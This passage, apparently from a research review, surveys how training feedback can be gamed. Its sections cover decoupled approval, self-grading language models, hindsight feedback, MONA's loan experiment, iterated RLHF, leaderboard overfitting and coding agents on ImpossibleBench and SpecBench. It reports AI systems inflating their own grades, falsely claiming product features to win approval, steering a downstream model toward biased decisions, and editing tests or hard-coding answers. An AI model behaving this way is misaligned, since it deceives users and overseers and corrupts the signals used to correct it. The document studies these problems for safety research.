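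Decoupled approval protects a grade on its way from the overseer to the training software, but it can't correct a grade that was wrong from the start. If a reviewer sincerely approves of the ten lazy "invalid date" tests, decoupled training reinforces them. Kumar and colleagues likewise distinguish tampering from reward gaming, in which the feedback arrives intact but doesn't reflect what the designers want.

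Decoupling may also make it harder to grade accurately. When the agent executes one command and the overseer grades another, the overseer never sees what the graded command would have done. A human reviewer would have to predict this, whereas the network in the experiments had learned it from the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking people to judge larger, more natural actions, such as where a robot should go rather than how each motor should move. But a larger action can also contain a sequence of tampering, which makes decoupling more important.

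The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle. Most agents in the main experiments trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could grade. Agents trained with other approval-based methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those experiments didn't test decoupling.

### What would change for language models?

Language models can learn to corrupt their own grades. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarize news articles. The models wrote an answer and then graded it. In one version of the training, this grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of quality.

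When Llama's own grade determined its reward on the summarization task, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external rewards. The self-grades exceeded the true quality by about 0.92 when they served as the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so part of the inflation was overconfidence that the reward hadn't caused. The effect was smaller on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

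Africa and Ting removed the incentive by ignoring the self-grade, which requires a reliable external grade. Decoupled approval is meant for cases where the agent can influence every available grade, so their experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't test this solution. Farquhar and colleagues tried a related scheme on a language model, but its approval depended on outcomes, and the exploit returned.

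The method would work better for coding agents than for models whose answers might persuade the reviewer. A coding agent's command affects the grade file only if the computer runs it, so a reviewer can safely read a command that the agent didn't execute. But a persuasive answer can sway a reviewer who merely reads it, so executing one answer and grading another doesn't help.

Training on human preferences can also favour particular answers without any deliberate persuasion. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how a model can influence the preference data used to train it, since people compare answers that the model wrote. If its biased answers are also better written, people may prefer them for their quality. The paper points out that the comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model can learn to favour the bias too. Only the biased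 answers gain this advantage, so it doesn't cancel as a constant offset would.

Uesato and colleagues mention a related design, the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017. Counterfactual oracles are question-answering systems that never learn from an answer a human supervisor has seen. The system therefore can't earn reward by persuading the supervisor, but training needs a way to score answers without a human reading them.

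Africa and Ting also warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, because a model that understands its situation might inflate its self-grades to influence whether developers deploy it.

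## Is it better to wait for the consequences before giving feedback?

Waiting helps when a judge would otherwise have to trust what an AI system says about the future. It can backfire when the system can produce outcomes that score well for the wrong reasons. Experiments have found both effects, although in the clearest success the researchers simulated the consequences instead of waiting for them.

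Suppose the coding agent could submit any of three patches for the leap-year fault. A reviewer can grade a patch as soon as they read it, or deploy it for a week and count the complaints. The grades below are invented.

| Patch | Grade on sight | Grade after a week in service |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function | 0.8 | 1 |
| Leaves the fault, but comes with a message reporting a full repair | 0.9 | 0 |
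| Hides the fault by switching off error reports | 0.2 | 1 |

If the reviewer grades immediately, the false report gets the highest grade because the reviewer believes it. After a week, the reviewer knows the report was false, but now grades the patch that hides the fault as highly as the real repair. Anyone reading that patch would have asked why it switched off the error reports.

Most chat assistants learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people usually compare a model's answers without first acting on them. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), this trains models towards superficial qualities that win immediate approval.

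### Foresight and hindsight

The value of advice depends on what the user does with it and what happens next. Someone who rates the advice immediately has to predict both, and the assistant's own words shape the prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards an assistant for making users too optimistic. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the rater a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

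The argument compares two ways to value a conversation. Let s stand for the facts, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer needs, and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect from what they do next.

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\,\sim\,\text{customer's beliefs}}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\,\sim\,\text{world model}}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

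The world model is a separate model that predicts what will happen, and it can be another language model. In both formulas, the conversation can change what the customer does, as advice should, but in the foresight value it can also change which facts the customer assumes.

For example, suppose a shop's catalogue doesn't list a television's resolution, and the world model gives a 10% chance that it is high enough for the customer. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the assistant claims that the resolution is high enough, the customer believes it and buys, so the foresight value is 1, but the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer under immediate feedback, but lower under hindsight feedback.

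Developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims. The prediction may still be wrong, but the assistant can't shift it by saying something false. If the world model wrongly put the chance at 60%, the lie would have a hindsight value of 0.2 and training would still reinforce it. An assistant could therefore learn to recommend whatever the world model consistently overrates.

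Liang and colleagues also calculated how much a judge misses by looking only N steps ahead. Later consequences can change the difference in value between two conversations by at most:

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ discounts the customer's future benefits, and r is the benefit at each step, which lies between a minimum and a maximum. If γ is 0.9 and the benefit ranges from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. Observing more steps therefore brings the judge's preferences closer to the customer's real interests. But the result assumes that the judge evaluates observed outcomes correctly, apart from random mistakes, so it doesn't cover outcomes that look good but aren't.

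### Happy customers with the wrong television

In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, an assistant helped customers choose among three products. It could see eight features of each product, while the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one essential requirement, and some also wanted the lowest price. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected training data as follows:

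1. The simulated customer talks to the assistants of two shops.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. With hindsight, the customer learns about the outcome, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement. With immediate feedback, this step is missing.
4. The customer chooses the shop with the better service.

The researchers trained each assistant on 10,000 such comparisons. They tried PPO, which trains the assistant using a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and DPO, which adjusts the assistant directly to match them.

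True utility was −1 if the purchase did not meet the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two assistants, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
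| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. Average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. Average utility was positive even when the assistant's own, less accurate model served as the simulator.

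PPO with immediate feedback did more damage than DPO (p = 0.00011), plausibly because PPO keeps sampling new answers and reinforcing those that score well, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

Real people responded much as the simulated customers had. The researchers recruited 200 participants for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used one DPO-trained assistant based on Llama-3-8B and ten used another. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

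| Measure | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' choice to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they did not show that one assistant was misleading people. The first ratings of the assistant trained with immediate feedback also had no significant correlation with true utility.

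The study took about five minutes and the purchases were imaginary. It shows that people judge better once they know the result, but it doesn't show how they would judge after using a product for months. The outcome was also unusually clear, because a product either met the requirement or didn't.

Hindsight can also miss part of the outcome. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but a customer who learns only about their own purchase would see no problem. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight and acknowledge that it may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices. They also tested a version that reveals the full information, which removes this problem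 but requires the developers to have that information.

### When the outcome rewards the exploit

Farquhar and colleagues obtained the opposite result in a loan experiment where they based approval on outcomes. MONA, their short-sighted training method, normally relies on an overseer who judges an action without seeing what follows. In the experiment, a model first summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone.

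The reward for the decision was deliberately flawed. It was 1 if the decision matched a recorded answer and −1 otherwise. The recorded answers agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time but with their nationality every time. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1.

Under ordinary MONA, a language model graded the summary by checking for references to nationality, and the exploit did not develop. The researchers then replaced this grade with a rollout, in which a frozen model, one that training did not change, read each summary and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

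Short-sighted training did not stop this, because the later result was now part of the immediate score. In terms of the theorem on control incentives, a path led from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the approval, so the agent could benefit from steering the frozen model even though it could no longer benefit from cooperating with its later self.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested how much the exploit under ordinary reinforcement learning depended on coordination between the two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared the reward from that model's decisions with the reward from the agent's own. The frozen model earned only slightly less early in training, so the first version of the exploit needed little coordination. By the end of training, the gap had grown to about half of the agent's reward. The frozen model therefore blocks only the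 later version, in which training has coordinated the two steps.

### Do the two results conflict?

In both experiments, the policy influences the outcome. The shopping assistant influences what the customer buys, and the loan agent influences what the frozen model decides. The table shows where the experiments differ.

| | Shopping assistant | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | A false claim in a conversation | A summary that prepares a biased decision |
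| Who acts on the policy's text | A simulated customer | A frozen language model |
| What the policy can influence | The customer's choice, but not the product's features | The decision, but not the recorded answer |
| What earns a high score | Buying a suitable product | Matching biased answers |

The last row explains most of the disagreement. In the shop, a false claim usually led to a bad purchase, so seeing the outcome exposed the claim. The exploit in the loan experiment raised the score, so feedback based on the outcome rewarded it. If the recorded answers had depended only on cash flow, the agent would have had no reason to convey nationality. Hindsight would have worked badly in the shop if the outcome had been the seller's revenue.

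The two teams still disagree about what to do when developers don't know whether the outcome score is flawed. Liang and colleagues consider judgements about the past more reliable than predictions because an assistant can influence them less. Farquhar and colleagues expect future systems to find outcomes that score well for reasons no overseer understands. They would not let outcomes affect approval, and would use other methods against false claims and flattery, which MONA doesn't prevent because they are single-step exploits. Neither team tested its preferred feedback on the other's kind of exploit.

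Some options fall between pure prediction and real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could finish the task in a simulator and base approval on the result. An exploit would then earn approval only if the overseer completed it, perhaps without noticing. They consider it less safe to let the agent finish the task in the simulator, because this restores nearly all the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning, although the agent still couldn't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. Hindsight simulation is closer to having the overseer finish the task, since a simulated customer, rather than the agent, makes the purchase.

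Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, but they did not measure where safety starts to fail. Heath investigated this with several kinds of approval, but the short training runs were inconclusive.

### The price of waiting 60 days

Real consequences also take time, and the policy keeps acting in the meantime. Spotify faces this problem when it recommends new podcasts. It wants listeners to return to a show regularly, but it measures this over about 60 days, so the results come too late to guide recommendations while the show is new.

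*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about those it chose. The reward is the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. The method predicts this total from all the listening so far and updates the prediction every day, rather than measuring success at a single moment.

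The method learns from older shows how early listening relates to the final total. With a single early measurement, the prediction for a new show is:

$$\hat{R} = \bar{R} + \frac{c}{v + n/M}\,(x-\bar{x})$$

Here x is the average early activity of the show's M listeners, and x̄ and R̄ are the average early activity and final total on older shows. The covariance c measures how closely the two vary together across shows. The variance v measures how much early activity differs between shows, and n measures how much it differs between listeners of the same show.

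Suppose older shows averaged 1 active day in the first eight and 4 in total, and each extra early day was associated with 3 more days in total. A new show with 1.5 early days and very many listeners has a predicted total of 4 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5. If the show has so few listeners that n/M equals v, the adjustment is half as large and the prediction is 4.75. The program also tracks how uncertain each prediction is, so it keeps trying shows that might still turn out well.

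In Spotify's data, the first eight days could explain half of the variation between shows, and the first month could explain 95%, assuming a very large number of listeners. McDonald and colleagues then simulated recommendations from a set of 200 shows over 180 days, using real listening records. They compared four kinds of feedback:

- **Day two only.** The program counted whether listeners returned the next day. It did about as well as the combined method for the first month, then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that were good at bringing people back once.
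- **Full delay.** The program waited for the complete record, so it had learned nothing for the first two months.
- **Combined.** The program used each day's data as it arrived, and it performed much better overall than either of the first two.
- **Immediate full record.** The program received all 60 days of data at once. This is impossible in practice, but it gives an upper limit, and the combined method came close to it.

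Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) extended this work in a second paper titled *Impatient Bandits*. When they replaced the oldest show with a new one every day, waiting for the full record did no better than using day two alone, and the combined method lost less than half as much as either. Early data were useful only because the program had already learned from older shows what those data predicted. When the researchers removed what it had learned, the combined method did only about as well as waiting.

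Spotify also tested the method on real users for two months. The control group's recommendations were already chosen to increase long-term listening, but were based only on complete 60-day records. Adding early data increased the days of listening per recommendation shown by over 50% for recently released shows and by 7% across all shows, though slightly fewer recommendations led people to try a new show. Spotify later adopted the method for its podcast recommendations.

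These results don't show that the method would resist reward hacking. A podcast doesn't change in response to each day's ranking, whereas training changes a language model to produce more of whatever scores well. If a model learned to raise the early signals without improving the outcome, predictions based on the relationship in older data would be too high. The error could last until complete outcomes arrived. If the model were updated once a day and each update raised the odds of using an exploit by 5%, an exploit used in 1% of attempts would be used in about 16% after 60 days.

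Repeated listening is also only a proxy for what users value. Someone may return to a show out of habit and later regret the time they spent, so measuring listening for longer doesn't show whether the recommendation was good for them.

### Choosing when to grade

Waiting is most useful when the outcome lets the judge check something it would otherwise have to ask the agent about. The outcome has to measure what the developers want, be impossible for the agent to fake, and arrive within the waiting period. A fault that appears only on 29 February would go unnoticed during a week of use in March, but a test with the computer's clock set to that date would reveal it in seconds. Where such a test or a good simulator exists, developers can see the consequences without waiting.

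Waiting is harmful when the agent can improve the measured outcome in ways the judge would have rejected on sight, such as switching off error reports. It is also harmful when the policy changes faster than the results arrive, or when so much else happens in the meantime that nobody can tell which action caused the result.

A reviewer could also grade each patch twice, before and after seeing its consequences, and use the lower grade. In the opening example, the real repair would score 0.8, the hidden fault 0.2 and the false report 0. The reviewer could then mark down a false claim after a bad outcome, without giving credit to a patch that looked wrong but was followed by a good outcome. None of these experiments tested this rule, and it would fail if the agent hid the fault in a way that also looked harmless to the reviewer.

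## How often should the judge be updated and consulted?

Updating the judge during training usually helps, because new judgements cover behaviour that the policy has only recently learned. Consulting the judge less often may also help, because every score reveals something about the judge's mistakes. The evidence for this second claim comes mostly from statistics rather than experiments on policies.

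Collecting feedback in batches affects how easily the agent can exploit both the reward model's errors and the reviewers' oversights. Suppose reviewers have time for 10,000 comparisons between the coding agent's patches. The developers train a reward model on these comparisons, and it scores the much larger number of attempts that training requires. If the reviewers make every comparison before training starts, the agent can't learn which new tricks fool them, because they never see any. But the agent trains against the same reward model for the whole run, so it has plenty of time to find that model's errors. If the reviewers instead work in ten rounds of 1,000, they can correct the reward model nine times, but the agent also gets nine opportunities to discover what they overlook.

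### A judge trained only on early play

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the real score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward predictor learned from their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. All three steps ran at the same time, so later clips showed what the agent had learned so far.

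To test whether timing mattered, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also included a version that gathered all the comparisons at the beginning. Agents trained this way performed poorly. Human error can't explain the result, because a program made the choices using the real score, with 700 comparisons per robot task and about 5,500 per game. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

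Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a predictor trained on early play captures only part of the real reward. In Pong, a beginner loses many points and wins few, so early clips probably show why missing the ball is bad but show little about how to win.

More comparisons of early play may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model usually can't reproduce human judgement exactly, so its best approximation depends on which outputs it has to fit. When the policy's outputs change, the best approximation changes too. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the original policy.

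The Pong result is direct evidence that updating the judge matters, but it doesn't show how often to update it. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues reduced the rate of comparisons to about half its starting value after 5 million frames and about a tenth after 45 million. They wanted a predictor that was good from the start and could still adapt later, but they did not test other schedules.

### Retraining the judge in rounds

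Developers of language models often repeat a cycle in which they collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies whether this prevents overoptimization, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls.

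Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of feedback and training, and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. In each round, they added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million each. A model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges.

| Design choice | Options | Result |
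|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | The newest round, a sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Everything so far worked best |
| Reward model for the policy | The newest one, or various combinations of old and new ones | Little difference with small reward models, but combinations improved with larger ones |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original model, the previous policy, or a blend of the two | The original model was the most reliable |

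In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy drifted far enough from the original model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model could drift just as far without this collapse. The gap between the reward model's scores and the simulated human's scores also narrowed. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

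Part of the benefit could come from more data, since a reward model trained on all the rounds had four times as many comparisons by the end. But the collapse also disappeared when each reward model was trained only on the newest round, so fresh comparisons helped even when their number didn't grow. This version had only four random seeds, compared with eight for the others.

A better judge couldn't always repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average quality stayed poor in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers. If a policy rarely samples good answers, even an accurate judge has few to reinforce. Blending the previous policy with the original one helped on average, but not in the worst runs.

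*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the judge was updated while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on up to 200,000 comparisons, again made by a larger model instead of people. In one version, all the comparisons were between responses from the original model. Another version collected new comparisons and retrained both Gemma and the judge after every 400 batches of 64, or about eight times in total. A third updated both after every batch.

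The two versions that updated the judge produced much better answers than the one that didn't. The comparison between one round and eight has few confounds, because both versions trained their policies in much the same way. The version that updated the judge after every batch also learned from the best and worst of 16 answers, so its results don't isolate the effect of more frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter intervals between rounds bring larger gains, but they tested only one interval.

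Even with updates after every batch, earlier methods improved at first and then suddenly got much worse. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive number to every training signal, a change unrelated to how current the judge is. They measured how often the simulated human preferred the new policy's answers to the original model's, not reward hacking itself. A policy could therefore score well by fooling the simulated human, though not by exploiting only the reward model.

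### Can the judge stay ahead?

Many recent systems score answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model checks. According to *CARE* (2026), a rubric can fail because a criterion contains a loophole or because no criterion covers a new kind of hack. The paper recommends updating the rubric as hacks emerge, much as developers of chat assistants collect fresh human feedback. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model that writes research reports, because fixed rubrics don't adapt to the new evidence and behaviour the model produces.

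*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that these updates respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown, and proposes looking for loopholes before training begins. Closing one loophole may also lead the policy to exploit another, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the policy exploits the judge, developers repair it, and the policy adapts to the repair during further training.

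*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the scoring criteria at every training step without waiting for new feedback. It leaves out a random part of the rubric and scores all answers to the same question on the remaining criteria. This makes it harder for the policy to earn reward with a fixed template, but it adds no information about what the developers want. A flawed criterion still rewards the exploit whenever it is used, and the method can't supply criteria missing from the full rubric.

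Updating a reward model on poor labels can also introduce errors. *Cooper* (2025) trains a reward model alongside the policy. It uses strict rules to identify correct answers and alters answers to create incorrect ones. The reward model's accuracy stayed stable during training, which the paper attributes to these reliable labels. The paper credits its gains mainly to preventing reward hacking.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares a reward model that is lightly updated during training with a frozen one. With the updates, the policy moved further from its starting point, which usually increases the risk of overoptimization, but it still performed better. This supports updating the judge, though better performance doesn't show how much hacking the updates prevented.

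### What repeated scoring reveals

The case for consulting a judge less often comes from machine learning competitions. Participants predict hidden labels, such as whether people will like a photograph, and a public leaderboard shows how accurate each submission is. If they keep adjusting their predictions to improve their score, they may fit the quirks of the test set instead of getting better at the task, a problem statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

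*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a participant can do this without looking at the photographs. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, each equally likely to be yes or no. The participant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept sets average only about 50.6%, but their errors partly cancel in the vote. The combined submission should score about 61% on the leaderboard but would still get only 50% on new photographs.

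The false improvement grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. To produce it, the participant needs the scores of earlier submissions to decide which guesses to keep.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if a submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. It also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. The table shows an invented sequence with a margin of 0.02, where lower error is better.

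| Submission | Error on the hidden labels | Error needed for a new score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | Any | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.305 | Below 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.298 | Below 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.287 | Below 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.330 | Below 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.271 | Below 0.28 | 0.28 |

The participant gets the same reply to submissions 4 and 5, although one is better than the current best and the other is much worse. The participant therefore can't use small differences, which may be due to chance, to guide the next attempt.

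Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is very likely to satisfy:

$$\max_{1\le t\le k}\left|\min_{i\le t} R_{\mathcal D}(f_i)-R_t\right| \;\le\; O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

Here R_D(fᵢ) is the true error rate of submission i, and Rₜ is the score shown after t submissions. The left side is the largest gap, over all t, between the displayed score and the true error of the best submission so far.

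The proof counts the possible sequences of replies to a participant's submissions. With a margin of 0.02, the displayed score can improve at most about 50 times, and every other reply repeats the previous one. The participant's choices can therefore depend only on when the improvements happened and how large they were. This limits the number of submissions that could arise, so a large enough test set is likely to measure all of them accurately.

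With 4,000 labels, increasing the number of submissions from a thousand to a million raises the bound by only about 13%. But the bound is a worst-case guarantee and can be loose. For a thousand submissions, even with the best margin, it guarantees only that the displayed error is within about 0.22 of the true value, with 95% confidence. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack on a test set of this size, the Ladder was far more accurate than ordinary scoring.

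They also tested the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a real photo competition. It produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so hiding small improvements did little harm. But the participants had hardly overfitted, so this test couldn't show much benefit.

Grouping submissions into rounds can also help. Blum and Hardt describe an earlier algorithm whose error bound grows with √(r log k / n), where r is the number of rounds in which participants can react to scores. If 1,000 submissions arrive in 10 rounds rather than 1,000, the bound becomes ten times smaller. The judge still scores every submission, but participants have fewer chances to use those scores to choose what to submit next.

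### How far the comparison with training goes

Like a competition participant, a policy uses past scores to decide what to try next, so each update that uses new scores is like another round of the competition. Fewer updates with the same judge should therefore give the policy less information about the judge's random errors. This is an inference from Blum and Hardt's mathematical analysis of competitions, which did not involve training policies.

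The comparison fails when the judge's errors aren't random. The Ladder's guarantee assumes that the hidden labels are correct and the test set is a fair sample, so it doesn't cover tests that measure the wrong thing. If the coding agent deletes the checks and its score rises from 20% to 100%, the improvement exceeds any reasonable margin, and the Ladder reports it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) contains an example of each kind of error. In one case, an automated prompt optimiser exploited a judge's preference for certain keywords by rewriting the prompt so that every answer began with boilerplate containing them. A larger test set would not have fixed this, because the judge's preference was systematic. In the other case, developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a set of 15 examples, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of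 54. The Ladder is designed for this second problem, where repeated adjustment overfits a small sample.

Using the Ladder's replies as rewards would also make learning difficult, because most attempts would receive the same score, which would hide the small differences that training depends on.

The method fits better when developers use a test set to choose among finished models. They could adopt a new version only if it beats the current one by a clear margin on tests that don't affect training. They would still have to count everyone who uses those tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant controls M accounts, the data needed for the same accuracy grows roughly in proportion to M. Twenty teams that share their results but keep separate best scores could therefore need about twenty times as much test data.

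### Feedback while the model is working

A model can also learn to exploit a judge within a single task, without any change to its weights, by submitting an answer, reading the feedback and trying again. In 2024, Pan, Jones and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking and showed how such feedback loops can produce harmful side effects.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies a language model that revises its writing using another model's comments and scores, and counts it as hacking when those scores diverge from human ratings. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could learn to game a task by reflecting on their earlier attempts, without special training.

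In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect of repeated feedback on coding agents. They changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognized a particular input.

On one set of realistic software tasks, allowing several submissions with feedback on failed tests raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

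Allowing up to ten attempts increases cheating only slightly. If each attempt had an independent 33% chance of cheating successfully, ten attempts would bring the rate to about 98%. Most agents apparently either cheated early or never cheated successfully. Agents with only one submission could also read the tests and run code before submitting, so they had some feedback too.

Letting agents stop and ask for human help had a larger effect. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Agents may therefore have cheated partly because they had no acceptable way to report that a task was impossible.

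Feedback can also mislead an agent that cannot tamper with the tests. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results and found that even recent models sometimes changed correct programs to satisfy them. Repeated feedback makes the work worse whenever the agent abandons a correct answer because a mistaken judge rejected it.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied coding agents on much longer tasks, such as building a database or a compiler. The agents could repeatedly run a visible set of tests, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Taking more steps didn't reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden test results, and in several settings it widened the gap.

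In one compiler task, an early version passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure later replaced it with a program that looked up stored answers and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. No training took place, so selection alone was enough to favour the exploit.

An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues measured this over 100 steps on tasks in which an agent tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of one component, and the hidden score measured the speed of a complete training program that used it. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that improved on the hidden one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Each step gave the agent more feedback but also more time to change the code, so the study doesn't separate the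 two effects.

They also tested whether agents hacked less if they regularly reviewed their own work for signs of reward hacking. The table gives hacking rates for the processor tasks and for a second set on scheduling, packing and similar problems.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Processor tasks | Scheduling and packing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
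| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

These results don't identify a best frequency, because there is no obvious reason why reviewing after 15% of steps should work much better than after 10% or 20%. On the second set of tasks, reviewing each new best score was followed by more hacking. The agents still had to maximize the same visible score, and a review gave them no new evidence about the hidden one.

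Adding visible tests didn't always help either. In *SpecBench*, tests that combined several features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 to 9 percentage points, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and can backfire when the work is too difficult.

Repeatedly selecting for higher scores doesn't always increase hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the software around an AI agent and keeps the versions that score better. Later versions hacked less on a separate set of processor tasks, even though the score never measured hacking. The paper doesn't identify which changes caused the decline. The score may have rewarded careful work that carried over to the processor tasks.
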